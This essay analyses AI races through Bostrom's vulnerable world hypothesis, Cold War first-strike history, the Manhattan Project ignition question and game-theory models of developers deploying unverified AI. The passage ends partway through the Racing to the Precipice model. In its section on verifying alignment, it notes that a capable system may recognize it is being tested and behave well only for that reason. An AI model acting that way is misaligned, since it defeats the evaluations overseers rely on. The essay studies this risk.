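# Races for decisive strategic advantage and the incentive to deploy unverified AI

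## Background: dangerous inventions, first strikes and decisive advantage

An AI race is a competition between companies or states to build highly capable artificial intelligence before their rivals do. They often compete for ordinary gains such as sales or prestige, but some participants and observers expect a lead so great that nobody could ever challenge the winner. A developer who believes this has a reason to hurry, and may deploy a system before anyone knows whether it will do what its makers want. If it doesn't, people who had no part in the decision may be harmed.

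Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the name "decisive strategic advantage" to what the racers are competing for. A later paper described a class of inventions that tempt powerful actors into ruinous acts. Its main example is nuclear weapons, because Cold War strategists had already worked out how two governments that both want peace could end up at war.

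### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey. A black ball would be a technology that invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care, and it cannot un-invent a technology.

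The atomic bomb shows what he means by luck. Building one takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. If a battery, a piece of glass and a metal object had been enough, any science student could have destroyed a city, and no ban on physics research would have kept the secret for long.

The hypothesis is that the urn holds at least one black ball. Its exact claim is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless the world has moved far enough out of what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition.

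The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is now, and Bostrom gives it three features. First, states have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to stop every small group from doing something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. Second, the capacity for global governance is limited. There is no reliable mechanism for solving global coordination problems, especially where vital national security interests are at stake. Third, people and states have diverse motives. Many care a good deal about money, power, status and comfort, while a few actors, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even if doing so greatly harmed them.

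Bostrom defines "devastation" as any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall in global GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts for over a decade. As a share of population, 15 per cent is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. In the Great Depression, world GDP fell by perhaps 15 per cent and mostly recovered within a few years. Bostrom deliberately sets this threshold below extinction, because he wants a level of harm that would persuade even people who distrust surveillance or world government that drastic change was worth it.

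He calls it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Even if it is true, civilization is not necessarily doomed, because the world might leave the default condition in time.

Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities by how the devastation comes about. In Type-1 ("easy nukes"), mass destruction becomes so easy that it is carried out by the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. In Type-2a ("safe first strike"), a few powerful actors can devastate civilization and have incentives to use that ability. In Type-2b ("worse global warming"), many weak actors each have an incentive to do slight damage, which adds up to a catastrophe. In Type-0 ("surprising strangelets", after an imagined physics experiment that converts the planet into strange matter), a technology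 carries a hidden risk, and people who are well coordinated and ordinarily careful set off the disaster through bad luck.

The danger in Type-1 comes from the number of people who could release a doomsday pathogen, since only someone with very unusual values would do it. Type-2a doesn't depend on unusual values, because a nuclear first strike becomes likely when the situation gives a government with ordinary motives a good reason to launch one.

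### First strikes and second strikes

For part of the 1950s the United States was in something like that situation. Only aircraft could deliver its atomic bombs. In a crisis the bombers were to fly to overseas bases, refuel, load their weapons and go on to their targets. Many of those bases lay within Soviet range, and the Air Force parked the bombers close together, near the fuel tanks. A team under Albert Wohlstetter at the RAND Corporation worked out that an attack with 120 bombs of 40 kilotons each could destroy 75 to 85 per cent of the B-47 bombers that had moved overseas, according to the history in Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013), a US Army War College volume.

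Making the bomber force safer would take years and a lot of money. A quicker remedy was to launch first on sufficient warning that the Soviet Union was about to attack, and pre-emption became a key feature of American war plans. President Eisenhower understood well how vulnerable the bombers were on the ground. Commanders could recall a force already in the air, he said, but "if it stayed on the ground it might never get off". Another reason for pre-emption was that he counted on early nuclear use to offset the larger armies of the Soviet bloc.

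Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, argued that deterrence depends on the ability to strike second, which a comparison of the two arsenals' sizes does not measure. Enough weapons must survive the attack, receive the order, reach enemy territory, get through its defences and destroy their targets. Weapons that an enemy can destroy on the ground are useful only for striking first. One commentator had supposed that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that even if each bomber were kept in a very strong shelter at a separate site, its chance of surviving would be about one in a million.

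This worry about American weakness became a theory of how wars start when strategists applied the same reasoning to both sides. Wohlstetter compared two powers with vulnerable forces to gunfighters in a Western, each of whom can escape unharmed by shooting first but cannot reasonably hope to otherwise. Colby and Gerson note that the analysts had little or no evidence that Soviet leaders thought this way, and simply assumed that the Soviets would respond to vulnerability as the Americans had.

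Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the US Navy, argued that submarines armed with the new Polaris missile would remove "the constant pressure to strike first in order to avoid being disarmed", because the enemy could not find them to destroy them in a surprise attack. Burke was competing with the Air Force for money at the time, but his argument was a good one, and it applied to Soviet submarines too. Senators later asked Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, why he was pleased that the Soviet Union was building invulnerable forces. He answered that Soviet leaders would never consider attacking unless they thought they were open to attack.

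By the mid-1960s both superpowers had a reasonably secure second-strike capability, which many nuclear strategists credit with stabilizing the standoff. The alternatives to submarines all had drawbacks. Keeping armed bombers constantly in the air was expensive and risked accidents. Hardened silos protected the missiles inside them, but a side that built enough of them could also strike first.

Long and Green, in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, find that American intelligence was quite successful at tracking Soviet submarines and mobile missiles, and that second-strike forces were far more vulnerable than most analysts have assumed. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet who recalled a period when the United States could identify Soviet submarines by hull number and knew exactly where they were. If that is right, some of the calm of those years may have depended on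 governments believing their submarines were safer than they were.

Bostrom's counterfactual removes the protections. In it, a new technology would make missile submarines easy to track. Nuclear weapons would also be more fragile, so that one explosion would destroy other warheads across a much wider radius. Missile launches would be very hard to detect, so neither side could fire back while the enemy's missiles were still on their way. Both sides might then be unable to guarantee retaliation. Whichever side struck first would survive relatively unscathed, and the less aggressive side would perish. Mutual fear could easily set off a war that neither government had wanted.

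The strike in this story is only relatively safe. Bostrom concedes that fallout would reach the attacker's allies and, to a degree, its own territory, and that a worldwide depression would follow. War planners of the period also largely ignored nuclear winter, the global cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause. An attacker's leaders could therefore order a strike believing their country would be safe, and be badly wrong. If new technology made conquered land or resources much more valuable, governments could also be motivated by gain as well as fear.

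Bostrom draws his general definition from this case. The world has a Type-2a vulnerability when technology has advanced so far that a few powerful actors could devastate civilization and, as long as the semi-anarchic default condition lasts, have reasons to do it. The harm can also be a risk externality, a risk that one actor's choice imposes on others who did not choose it. Bostrom mentions a race to machine superintelligence as a possible real case.

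### The trust dilemma and the prisoner's dilemma

Game theory explains more exactly how fear can lead someone to strike first. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) describes a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows that the other may be thinking the same thing.

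Schelling gives this situation numbers. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first and B's second.

| | B holds back | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 0.5 |
| **A attacks** | 0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

If B holds back, A gets 1 by holding back too and only 0.5 by attacking. If B attacks, A gets −0.5 by holding back and 0 by attacking. So each side does best by doing what the other does. This is a trust dilemma, also known as a coordination game or stag hunt. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) explains that it has two Nash equilibria, which are combinations of choices that neither side can improve on by changing course alone. Both sides hold back in one equilibrium and attack in the other, and both prefer the first.

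Distrust ruins the good outcome when a side believes its rival is more likely than not to attack no matter what. Let *p* be the chance of that attack. Holding back is then worth (1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−0.5), or 1 − 1.5*p*. Attacking is worth (1 − *p*) × 0.5 + *p* × 0, or 0.5 − 0.5*p*. The two are equal when *p* is one half, and above that point attacking is worth more.

Schelling works through a fuller version in which each side has some known chance of attacking when it should not, whether through irrationality, a mistake or payoffs that the other side has misjudged. The threshold is the same. In his model, behaviour changes abruptly at that threshold, whereas intuition suggests that small fears would feed on each other and grow gradually. With a chance of 0.2 on each side, both still choose restraint. If the chance for even one side passes one half, the other has to attack in self-defence,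 and the first side, knowing this, attacks as well.

When the chance is 0.8 on each side, the game changes its character. A player who chooses restraint will now usually end up attacking anyway, so Schelling recalculates every payoff as an average over what might happen:

| | B chooses restraint | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses restraint** | 0.04, 0.04 | −0.1, 0.1 |
| **A attacks** | 0.1, −0.1 | 0, 0 |

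A now does better by attacking, whether B holds back (0.1 rather than 0.04) or attacks (0 rather than −0.1). The same is true for B, so both attack and get 0, although each would have got 0.04 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two prisoners who are interrogated separately and each gain by accusing the other. Mutual attack is its only equilibrium. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) applies the same structure to arms races: each state gains by arming whatever the others do, all would benefit from mutual restraint, and there is no authority above states to enforce a bargain.

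Which game a government is in affects what can stop it from racing. In a trust dilemma, reassurance may be enough, because a government that is confident of its rival's restraint no longer wants to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, that confidence makes racing more tempting, and only an enforceable agreement helps. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, and much of the disagreement about AI races is over whether they are right.

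### Decisive strategic advantage

The payoffs in such a table depend on what the winner expects to win. The largest prize is a decisive strategic advantage. Mateusz, a writer at the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes the definition from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*: a level of technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable" its holder "to achieve complete world domination". The holder could then establish what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order in which a single decision-making agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. The holder could also forcibly stop every other AI program, as *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) points out. That would end the race for good, which is one reason coming second looks so frightening.

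*Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) proposes a stricter test, under which the holder of a decisive advantage must have an effective countermeasure to every move its opponents could make. By that standard, a country that cannot find its rival's missile submarines has no decisive advantage, however good its laboratories and factories are. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology able to dominate the world of the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it.

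An ordinary first-mover advantage is any benefit of arriving first. A company might win early customers or set the technical standards that others have to follow, and a state might negotiate from a stronger position. Rivals lose something, but they survive and may catch up. Mateusz argues that even being "merely much more powerful" falls short of a decisive advantage. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but it didn't get the political outcome it wanted in any of them. These examples show that superior power doesn't guarantee control, but they are slightly weaker evidence than they seem. Mateusz is asking whether a country could impose its values without doing morally unacceptable harm, and a government with fewer scruples might need a smaller lead.

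Prominent advocates of racing rarely use Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has written of "robust military superiority", and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, of "decisive economic and military advantage". Mateusz treats both phrases as equivalent to Bostrom's, though Amodei's at least could describe something weaker. Whether AI could give anyone so large a lead is disputed. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that any single step in capability would be enough.

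### Unverified AI and deployment

Nuclear weapons have no aims of their own. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that advanced AI systems probably will have their own aims, and that a plan to use such systems to gain dominance may therefore be fundamentally flawed.

An AI system is aligned if it pursues the goals its developers intend. A system can be very good at its work and still be misaligned. Alignment is difficult partly because developers do not write a system's goals in directly. Instead, they train a neural network by adjusting an enormous number of internal values until its outputs score well on some measure. The score depends only on the outputs, and a system with the intended goals can give the same answers throughout training as one that has merely learned what earns a high score.

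To verify alignment, developers would have to tell those two systems apart. Testing behaviour helps, but tests cover only a sample of situations, and the most important situations are the hardest to stage. Nobody can safely give a system a real opportunity to seize control of a computer network to see whether it takes it. A capable system may also recognize that it is in a test and behave well for that reason. So developers would want a way to read the system's internal computations and find out what its behaviour is aimed at. They would also need reason to think the answer will still hold when the system meets new tasks or gains new abilities. All this takes time, and developers would have to repeat much of it after further training.

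Unverified AI is AI whose developers lack adequate evidence of this kind. It may be well aligned, but the people who deploy it do not know whether it is, and they expose everyone else as well as themselves to the risk that it is not.

In a race, it is useful to define "deployment" as any consequential use of a system, including use inside the company or government that built it, rather than only public release. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* expects that a national project racing towards superintelligence would by default automate AI development first, and then the development of whatever other technologies a decisive advantage requires, neither of which needs outside customers. A system that writes its developer's code or guards its servers already has opportunities to do harm, and one that helps to train its successor may pass on its own flaws. A laboratory could truthfully report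 that it had released nothing while relying on an unverified system for its most important work. Running a system in a sealed test environment does not count as deployment, as long as the system cannot affect anything outside it.

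## How an AI race resembles a safe first strike, and where it differs

Bostrom links nuclear bombs to AI through a hypothetical accident named after a real one, Castle Bravo. In that 1954 test of an early hydrogen bomb, the American designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons because they assumed that only one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel, lithium-6, would add to the explosion. The other form, lithium-7, added even more, and the yield was 15 megatons. Fallout poisoned islanders downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

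Twelve years before the Castle Bravo test, American physicists had calculated whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom thinks it was lucky that they made their mistake in the Castle Bravo calculation rather than in this one. He uses the name "Castle Bravissimo" for an imagined history in which air does ignite and the physicists miss this as easily as they missed the effect of lithium-7, so the first atomic test, in 1945, ends life on Earth.

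He then supposes that careful work had put the chance of ignition at 1 per cent, and that settling the matter would have taken another ten years of study. The leaders of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, would presumably have wanted the whole world to wait those ten years. But they would also have feared that Germany had an advanced project, and that Hitler might not stop for a 1 per cent risk. They might have decided to test the bomb anyway, to make a Nazi nuclear monopoly less likely.

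In an AI race, nobody wants to destroy anything, and the harm is only probable. Bostrom still counts it as a Type-2a vulnerability, because powerful people have an incentive to deploy the AI while everyone else bears the risk.

In note 29 to this passage, he discusses a race to superintelligence. He writes that competition could, in unfavourable circumstances, force a leading developer to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and giving up its lead to someone willing to take greater risks. He cites a model he built with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman. The race closely matches the earlier case, with verification in place of the ten years of study and the reckless rival in place of Germany.

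The main text also lists AI, along with biological weapons and swarms of killer drones, among the technologies that might one day create a first-strike problem. The worry there is that a state will deliberately use AI to cause destruction, whereas the developer in note 29 wants its system to be safe but runs out of time.

### What the ignition calculation concluded

Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could drive governments to tolerate catastrophic risks, Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). It isn't quite true, as the popular version of the Manhattan Project story has it, that the physicists tested the bomb without knowing whether the air would burn.

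In the summer of 1942, Edward Teller noticed that the heat of a nuclear explosion might start a fusion reaction in the surrounding air or water, which might spread around the world. Robert Oppenheimer told his superior, Arthur Compton, who later recalled thinking that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk any chance of ending humanity. According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), the group went straight back to the calculations, which convinced Teller and the others that a runaway reaction was impossible. It had looked possible only because Teller's assumptions were too pessimistic.

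Three of the project's scientists, including Teller, explained the physics in a 1946 report. When nitrogen nuclei fuse, they release energy, which can heat more nitrogen until it fuses too. The same heat makes electrons give off radiation, which escapes because air is transparent to it. The reaction spreads only if fusion supplies energy faster than radiation removes it.

The three scientists deliberately exaggerated the danger, for instance by assuming that nitrogen nuclei fuse whenever they collide with enough energy. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature, though only by a factor of about 1.6 at the very highest temperatures. A bomb would also have had to heat a ball of air more than 50 metres in radius to billions of degrees, far beyond what any planned weapon could do. The scientists concluded in their summary, reprinted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the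 Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, that "no self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions is likely to be started". They were less certain at the end of the report, where they called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

Hans Bethe, who headed the project's theoretical division, was more definite. In a 1946 article, later reprinted in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he told the public that existing atomic bombs could not set off a nuclear explosion in any natural substance on Earth (Bethe, 2020).

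The physicists had an answer well before the first test, but the race pushed them to keep working on the bomb while they were still looking for it. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* relates that Compton and Oppenheimer saw no option but to press ahead while they worked out the risk, because Germany might be building a bomb. By one account from 1959, Compton would let the project proceed only if the chance of disaster was below three in a million. That does not fit well with his own memory of refusing to run any chance at all, so it is hard to say what risk he would have accepted.

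Pressing ahead did little harm in the Manhattan Project, because nothing could explode until the bomb was finished three years later. Answering the safety question was much easier than building the bomb. AI developers may face the reverse, with a system that is ready to use long before anyone can show that it is aligned. They would then be in the Castle Bravissimo scenario, which the Manhattan Project never faced.

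Ord is not sure that the physicists deserve much credit for being right. Secrecy prevented outside review, and the scientists had a motive to find the bomb safe because their country wanted it badly. The same community later made a large error in a calculation for the Castle Bravo test, which it had worked on for longer and understood better. Ord suggests that a second team could have looked for the strongest reasons to stop. A company that checks its own AI system during a race has much the same conflict of interest, and arguably a harder problem.

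The Americans were also racing against a project that was further behind than they feared, and Hitler may have minded the risk more than they would have guessed. The German project had wrongly ruled out graphite for its reactors, and Ord says that it never discovered the mistake. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not tell him for certain whether a fission reaction would stay under control. Hitler, Speer wrote, was "plainly not delighted" by the idea of turning the Earth into a glowing star. Bostrom mentions in a note that this may have dampened Hitler's interest in the bomb, but Speer's recollection is thin evidence about Hitler's motives.

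### Telling a race from an accident

Bostrom has a test that can be used to classify a catastrophe caused by an unverified AI. It considers what the key actors would have done if they had been well coordinated. If they would still have gone ahead, believing that the benefits outweighed the costs, the disaster came from bad luck and the vulnerability is Type-0. If they would have held off together, it came from a failure to coordinate and the vulnerability is Type-2a. Bostrom admits that the original Castle Bravissimo doesn't clearly fit either type, which is why he uses the strangelet experiment as his example of Type-0.

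Some people inside AI companies describe their situation as a coordination failure. Axios quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI as saying, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." If Gao is right, a disaster would be Type-2a. But such statements are easy to make, and a developer that enjoys moving fast has good reason to blame its rivals.

The test's result also depends on who has to coordinate. Two companies could cooperate perfectly with each other and still rush, because they would split the profits between them while the danger fell on the whole world. Under the test, a resulting disaster would count as bad luck, which seems wrong. Bostrom sees a version of this problem in particle physics, where the people who fund experiments may care more about satisfying curiosity, and less about safety, than the public does. The test works better if the people exposed to the risk are among those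 who have to agree.

Sincere mistakes about risk also make a catastrophe harder to classify. If every developer believes the risk is 1 per cent when it is really 20 per cent, they might all go ahead even with a treaty in place, which looks like a Type-0 case. But a race cuts short the research that would have corrected the mistake, so a real catastrophe could easily result from both the mistake and the race.

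The classification matters because the remedies differ. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Ćirković objects that Bostrom treats invention too much like drawing balls at random. He argues that researchers should instead map the possible technologies in advance, find the black balls and leave them in the urn. Such a map would help a great deal against a hidden risk but less in a race, where developers already know that the technology may be a black ball and pursue it because someone else is pursuing it too. For similar reasons, Bostrom expects little from extra caution by a single actor in a Type-2a world.

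### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how the incentive works. Two equally matched developers, A and B, each decide whether to race or to wait until they have verified their system. Each values its own success at 1, its rival's success at 0.2 and a disaster at 0. A rushed system causes a disaster 20 per cent of the time, and a verified one 2 per cent. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one races, it finishes first. Only the developer that finishes first deploys its system.

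When both wait, each expects 0.98 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2), which is 0.588. When both race, the same sum with 0.8 in place of 0.98 gives 0.48. A developer that races alone gets 0.8 × 1, or 0.8, and the one that waited gets 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. A's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | B waits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0.588, 0.588 | 0.16, 0.8 |
| **A races** | 0.8, 0.16 | 0.48, 0.48 |

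A and B each do better by racing, whatever the other does. So both race and get 0.48 each, although each would get 0.588 if both waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it meets the test for Type-2a because two coordinated developers would wait, unless the delay itself destroyed more than about 18 per cent of the value of waiting.

Now raise the risk from a rushed system to 70 per cent:

| | B waits | B races |
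|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0.588, 0.588 | 0.06, 0.3 |
| **A races** | 0.3, 0.06 | 0.18, 0.18 |

Racing alone is now worth only 0.3, so a developer that trusts its rival to wait gains nothing by rushing. The only remaining motive to race is fear that the rival will. If B races, A gets 0.18 by racing and 0.06 by waiting. With these payoffs, A should race only if it thinks B is more than about 71 per cent likely to do so. The game becomes this kind of trust dilemma when the risk from rushing passes roughly 41 per cent.

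The value of 0.2 assigned to a rival's success matters as much as the risk. It represents enmity, or how close a rival's success is to being as bad as a disaster. If a rival's success were worth more than about 0.63, neither developer would want to race against a waiting rival, even at a 20 per cent risk. Bostrom makes the same point about bombs when he says a safe first strike would be far less alarming between countries that felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

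The argument also depends on the assumption that the loser never switches its system on. If both rushed systems go into use and each has an independent 70 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the world survives only 9 per cent of the time. Racing against a rival that also races is then worth 0.054, slightly less than the 0.06 from waiting, so even the fear that the rival will race is no longer a reason to race.

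These three cases correspond to three of the four strategic "worlds" in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), a model of two states that can race or pause. In "Preemption", a race is the only stable outcome. In "Trust", both states prefer a mutual pause but fear that the other will exploit it. In "Safe Harmony", both find it rational to pause. The fourth world, "Subversion", covers unequal rivals. In the model, Preemption prevails when the two sides are nearly level, which is worrying because a close race also leaves the least time for verification.

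### The two cases side by side

The example shows that an AI race can have the same incentives as a first strike, but the two are otherwise quite different.

| | Nuclear first strike | Deploying unverified AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm** | Intended | Accidental |
| **Fate of the actor** | Survives, if the strike works | Shares in any disaster |
| **Motive** | Mostly fear of being struck first | Gain and fear, depending on the risk |
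| **Visibility** | Obvious once warheads land | Perhaps none outside the building |
| **Time to decide** | Minutes or days in a crisis | Months, over many small decisions |
| **Number of actors** | Two superpowers | Several companies and states |
| **Retaliation** | Deters, if enough weapons survive | Cannot make a disaster any worse for the one who caused it |

A leader who orders a nuclear strike has to intend the deaths of millions. That is a powerful restraint, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. A developer who deploys an unverified system intends to make something useful and can believe the risk is small, so people who would never start a war might approve a deployment with a real chance of killing more people than a war would.

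A nuclear attacker acts mainly from fear, and has much to gain only in the special circumstances that Bostrom imagines. AI racers hope for commercial profit or military power from the start. Reassurance alone should therefore be less likely to persuade them to hold back, at least while they think the risk is low.

Secrecy makes reassurance harder still. A developer that uses an unverified system only internally may give no outward sign of it, and a rival cannot match restraint it cannot see. The slower pace partly compensates for this, because an AI developer has months in which to talk, inspect and reconsider, while Eisenhower's bomber crews might have had hours. But a race on that timescale has no single moment of launch at which someone has to take responsibility. Developers may relax their standards a little with each new system, without any one step looking reckless. Diplomacy is also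 slow, and Bostrom points out that international agreements can take decades even when everyone accepts that the stakes are high.

Having more developers makes premature deployment more likely, even if they all want the best for humanity. If they judge the risk differently, the most optimistic will deploy first, so the group acts on its most optimistic estimate, however poor that is. Bostrom and two colleagues named this the unilateralist's curse. If each of five developers has an independent 10 per cent chance of deploying too early, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one will. With ten developers, the chance is 65 per cent.

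Ord describes a group that avoided the curse, at least among its own members. In March 1939 Leo Szilard, Teller and Enrico Fermi met in New York to decide whether to publish their work on the nuclear chain reaction. Fermi wanted to publish and the other two didn't. After a long discussion, Fermi accepted the majority's view. Their agreement made little difference, because Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in France was not part of it and published its results in *Nature* that spring. Within days of the team's second article, Germany had a secret nuclear project.

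Retaliation is where the comparison with nuclear deterrence is weakest. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) sets out the difference in a short formula. Let *V* be the value of winning, *π* the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, *D* the damage that retaliation would do and *I* the cost of attacking. A strike breaks even when *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I* = 0, so the prize has to be worth at least

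*V*\* = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*.

If we ignore *I* and set *D* at 10, a prize of 1.1 is enough to justify a strike with a 90 per cent chance of working. The prize has to be 10 if the chance is 50 per cent, and 90 if the chance is 10 per cent. Missile submarines kept the peace by lowering *π*, and more destructive weapons helped by raising *D*.

In the paper's model of an AI race, the harm from a disaster, *D*, does not affect the threshold for deploying. A developer that waits suffers the same disaster if its rival deploys a system that fails, so *D* appears on both sides of the comparison between deploying and waiting, and cancels.

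This bleak result depends on the rival going ahead regardless. In the worked example, if B is certain to race, A prefers to race too, at any level of risk short of certainty. If A can trust B to wait, how bad a disaster would be matters again, because A's own decision to race raises the risk from 2 to 20 per cent. A worse disaster makes B's success look better by comparison, so the value A places on that success rises from 0.2. Once it passes about 0.63, A would rather wait. Fear of catastrophe can therefore still restrain a racer if it has some confidence that its rival will wait.

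Rivals can interfere before a system is finished, such as by sabotage. The crudest method is to attack the other side's data centres. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that the two countries at the forefront, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, which makes such an attack extremely dangerous.

An AI race could also make nuclear forces vulnerable to a first strike again. Bostrom cites research suggesting that advances in remote sensing, drones and AI already threaten the nuclear forces of smaller powers. If a government thought that its rival's AI would soon be able to find and destroy its missiles, it would be in the same position as governments with vulnerable bomber forces in the 1950s. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could overcome all available countermeasures. Even so, *Superintelligence and the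 Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that states could become quick to attack in a crisis even if the fear of a first strike were unjustified.

### Can a gamble be safe if it might kill the gambler?

One objection to the comparison is that a safe first strike is supposed to be safe for the attacker, but a company that deploys a misaligned superintelligence would be destroyed along with everyone else.

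The AI race still belongs in Type-2a, because the definition doesn't require the actor to survive, and "safe first strike" is only the name of an example. In the first version of the worked example, each developer knowingly prefers a gamble with a 20 per cent chance of disaster. The nuclear attacker, who overlooked nuclear winter, wasn't safe either.

The complaint does identify an important difference in how the two kinds of actor respond to greater danger. A nuclear attacker that learns its bombs will kill twice as many of the enemy has as much reason to strike first as before, but an AI developer that learns a rushed system is twice as dangerous has less reason to race. At a high enough risk, fear is the only reason left to race. *The Manhattan Trap* goes further and argues that the assumptions that might lead the United States to race also imply that racing is extremely dangerous for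 the United States itself.

Strong evidence of danger could therefore weaken an AI race, whereas it could never have weakened the case for a surprise attack. But the evidence would have to convince nearly everyone, because one developer that still put the risk at 5 per cent would keep racing and give the others a reason to fear it.

### Does a 20 per cent risk make devastation "extremely likely"?

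The vulnerable world hypothesis is that some level of technology makes the devastation of civilization extremely likely by default. A single gamble with a 20 per cent chance of disaster doesn't make devastation that likely, since civilization would usually survive it.

The definition of Type-1 and the hypothesis itself both include the phrase "extremely likely", but the definition of Type-2a leaves it out, and Bostrom applies that label to a 1 per cent chance of burning the atmosphere. We can therefore call an AI race a Type-2a vulnerability without showing that the urn holds a black ball. This concession matters because much of the paper's drama comes from the stronger claim.

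In Castle Bravissimo, the 1 per cent measures the physicists' ignorance, and further study would have shown that the true chance was either zero or one. The same may hold for AI. Current training methods may reliably produce aligned systems, or they may reliably fail once a system is capable enough, and a developer who says "20 per cent" may be unsure which is true. If the methods reliably fail, devastation by default is extremely likely, even though the developers don't know it.

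Repeated gambles could also make disaster "extremely likely". If each gamble carries an independent 20 per cent chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 67 per cent over five gambles and 89 per cent over ten. But the gambles may not be independent. If the only uncertainty is whether the methods work at all, one success is good evidence that the next attempt will succeed too, and the total risk stays much nearer to 20 per cent.

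If the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage, it can stop everyone else, so there may be only one gamble. With a smaller advantage, the race continues and the gambles accumulate, but each developer has less reason to take them. The argument for near-certain disaster therefore holds only if the prize is large enough to tempt developers but too small to end the race. A series of strong but temporary leads would meet both conditions.

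The economist Robin Hanson criticizes this style of reasoning in a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Some of his evidence is about whether individuals are becoming able to kill more people, which bears on Type-1 and not on races between great powers. His other worry does apply to races. He thinks that, just as hard cases make bad law, very unlikely but extreme scenarios may make bad policy, because it is so hard to weigh those that favour more government against those that favour less. How strongly this objection applies to an AI race depends on whether disaster is very unlikely. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* uses a risk of 15 per cent for the transition to superintelligence, based on large surveys of experts. Nobody can check this figure, but it is much too high to dismiss as a remote possibility.

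Hanson's concern about government is harder to answer, because Bostrom's solution for Type-2a is an authority strong enough to stop any state. Bostrom allows that, for the purposes of his hypothesis, a single superpower would be enough if it could impose order on the rest of the world in an emergency. The winner of an AI race might be such a power. A government could therefore treat the hypothesis as a reason to race, and accept the gamble that makes the race dangerous.

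## The case that racing makes it rational to cut safety

The two developers in the worked example could only race or wait, but real developers can also cut part of their safety work. They can test a system for two months instead of six, or fix only the easy flaws. Since 2013, researchers have built several mathematical models of how much safety a developer would give up to beat a rival. The developers in these models cut safety even though they know how large the risk is and would suffer from a disaster themselves.

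In each model, rivalry can make it rational to cut safety. The models differ on which racer takes the biggest risks and on whether the prospect of a worse disaster would make any racer more careful.

### How much safety a team gives up

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016), which Bostrom cites in his note on superintelligence, models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

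A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, so the team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0 and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

The number *μ* sets how much capability matters compared with cutting safety. When *μ* is 1.5, dropping every precaution makes up for two-thirds of the widest possible gap in capability. When *μ* is close to 0, capability hardly matters, and the team that takes the fewest precautions wins.

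Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when people knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. It is a worse description of companies that can measure their systems against their rivals'. The teams are all in the same position, so they all choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*:

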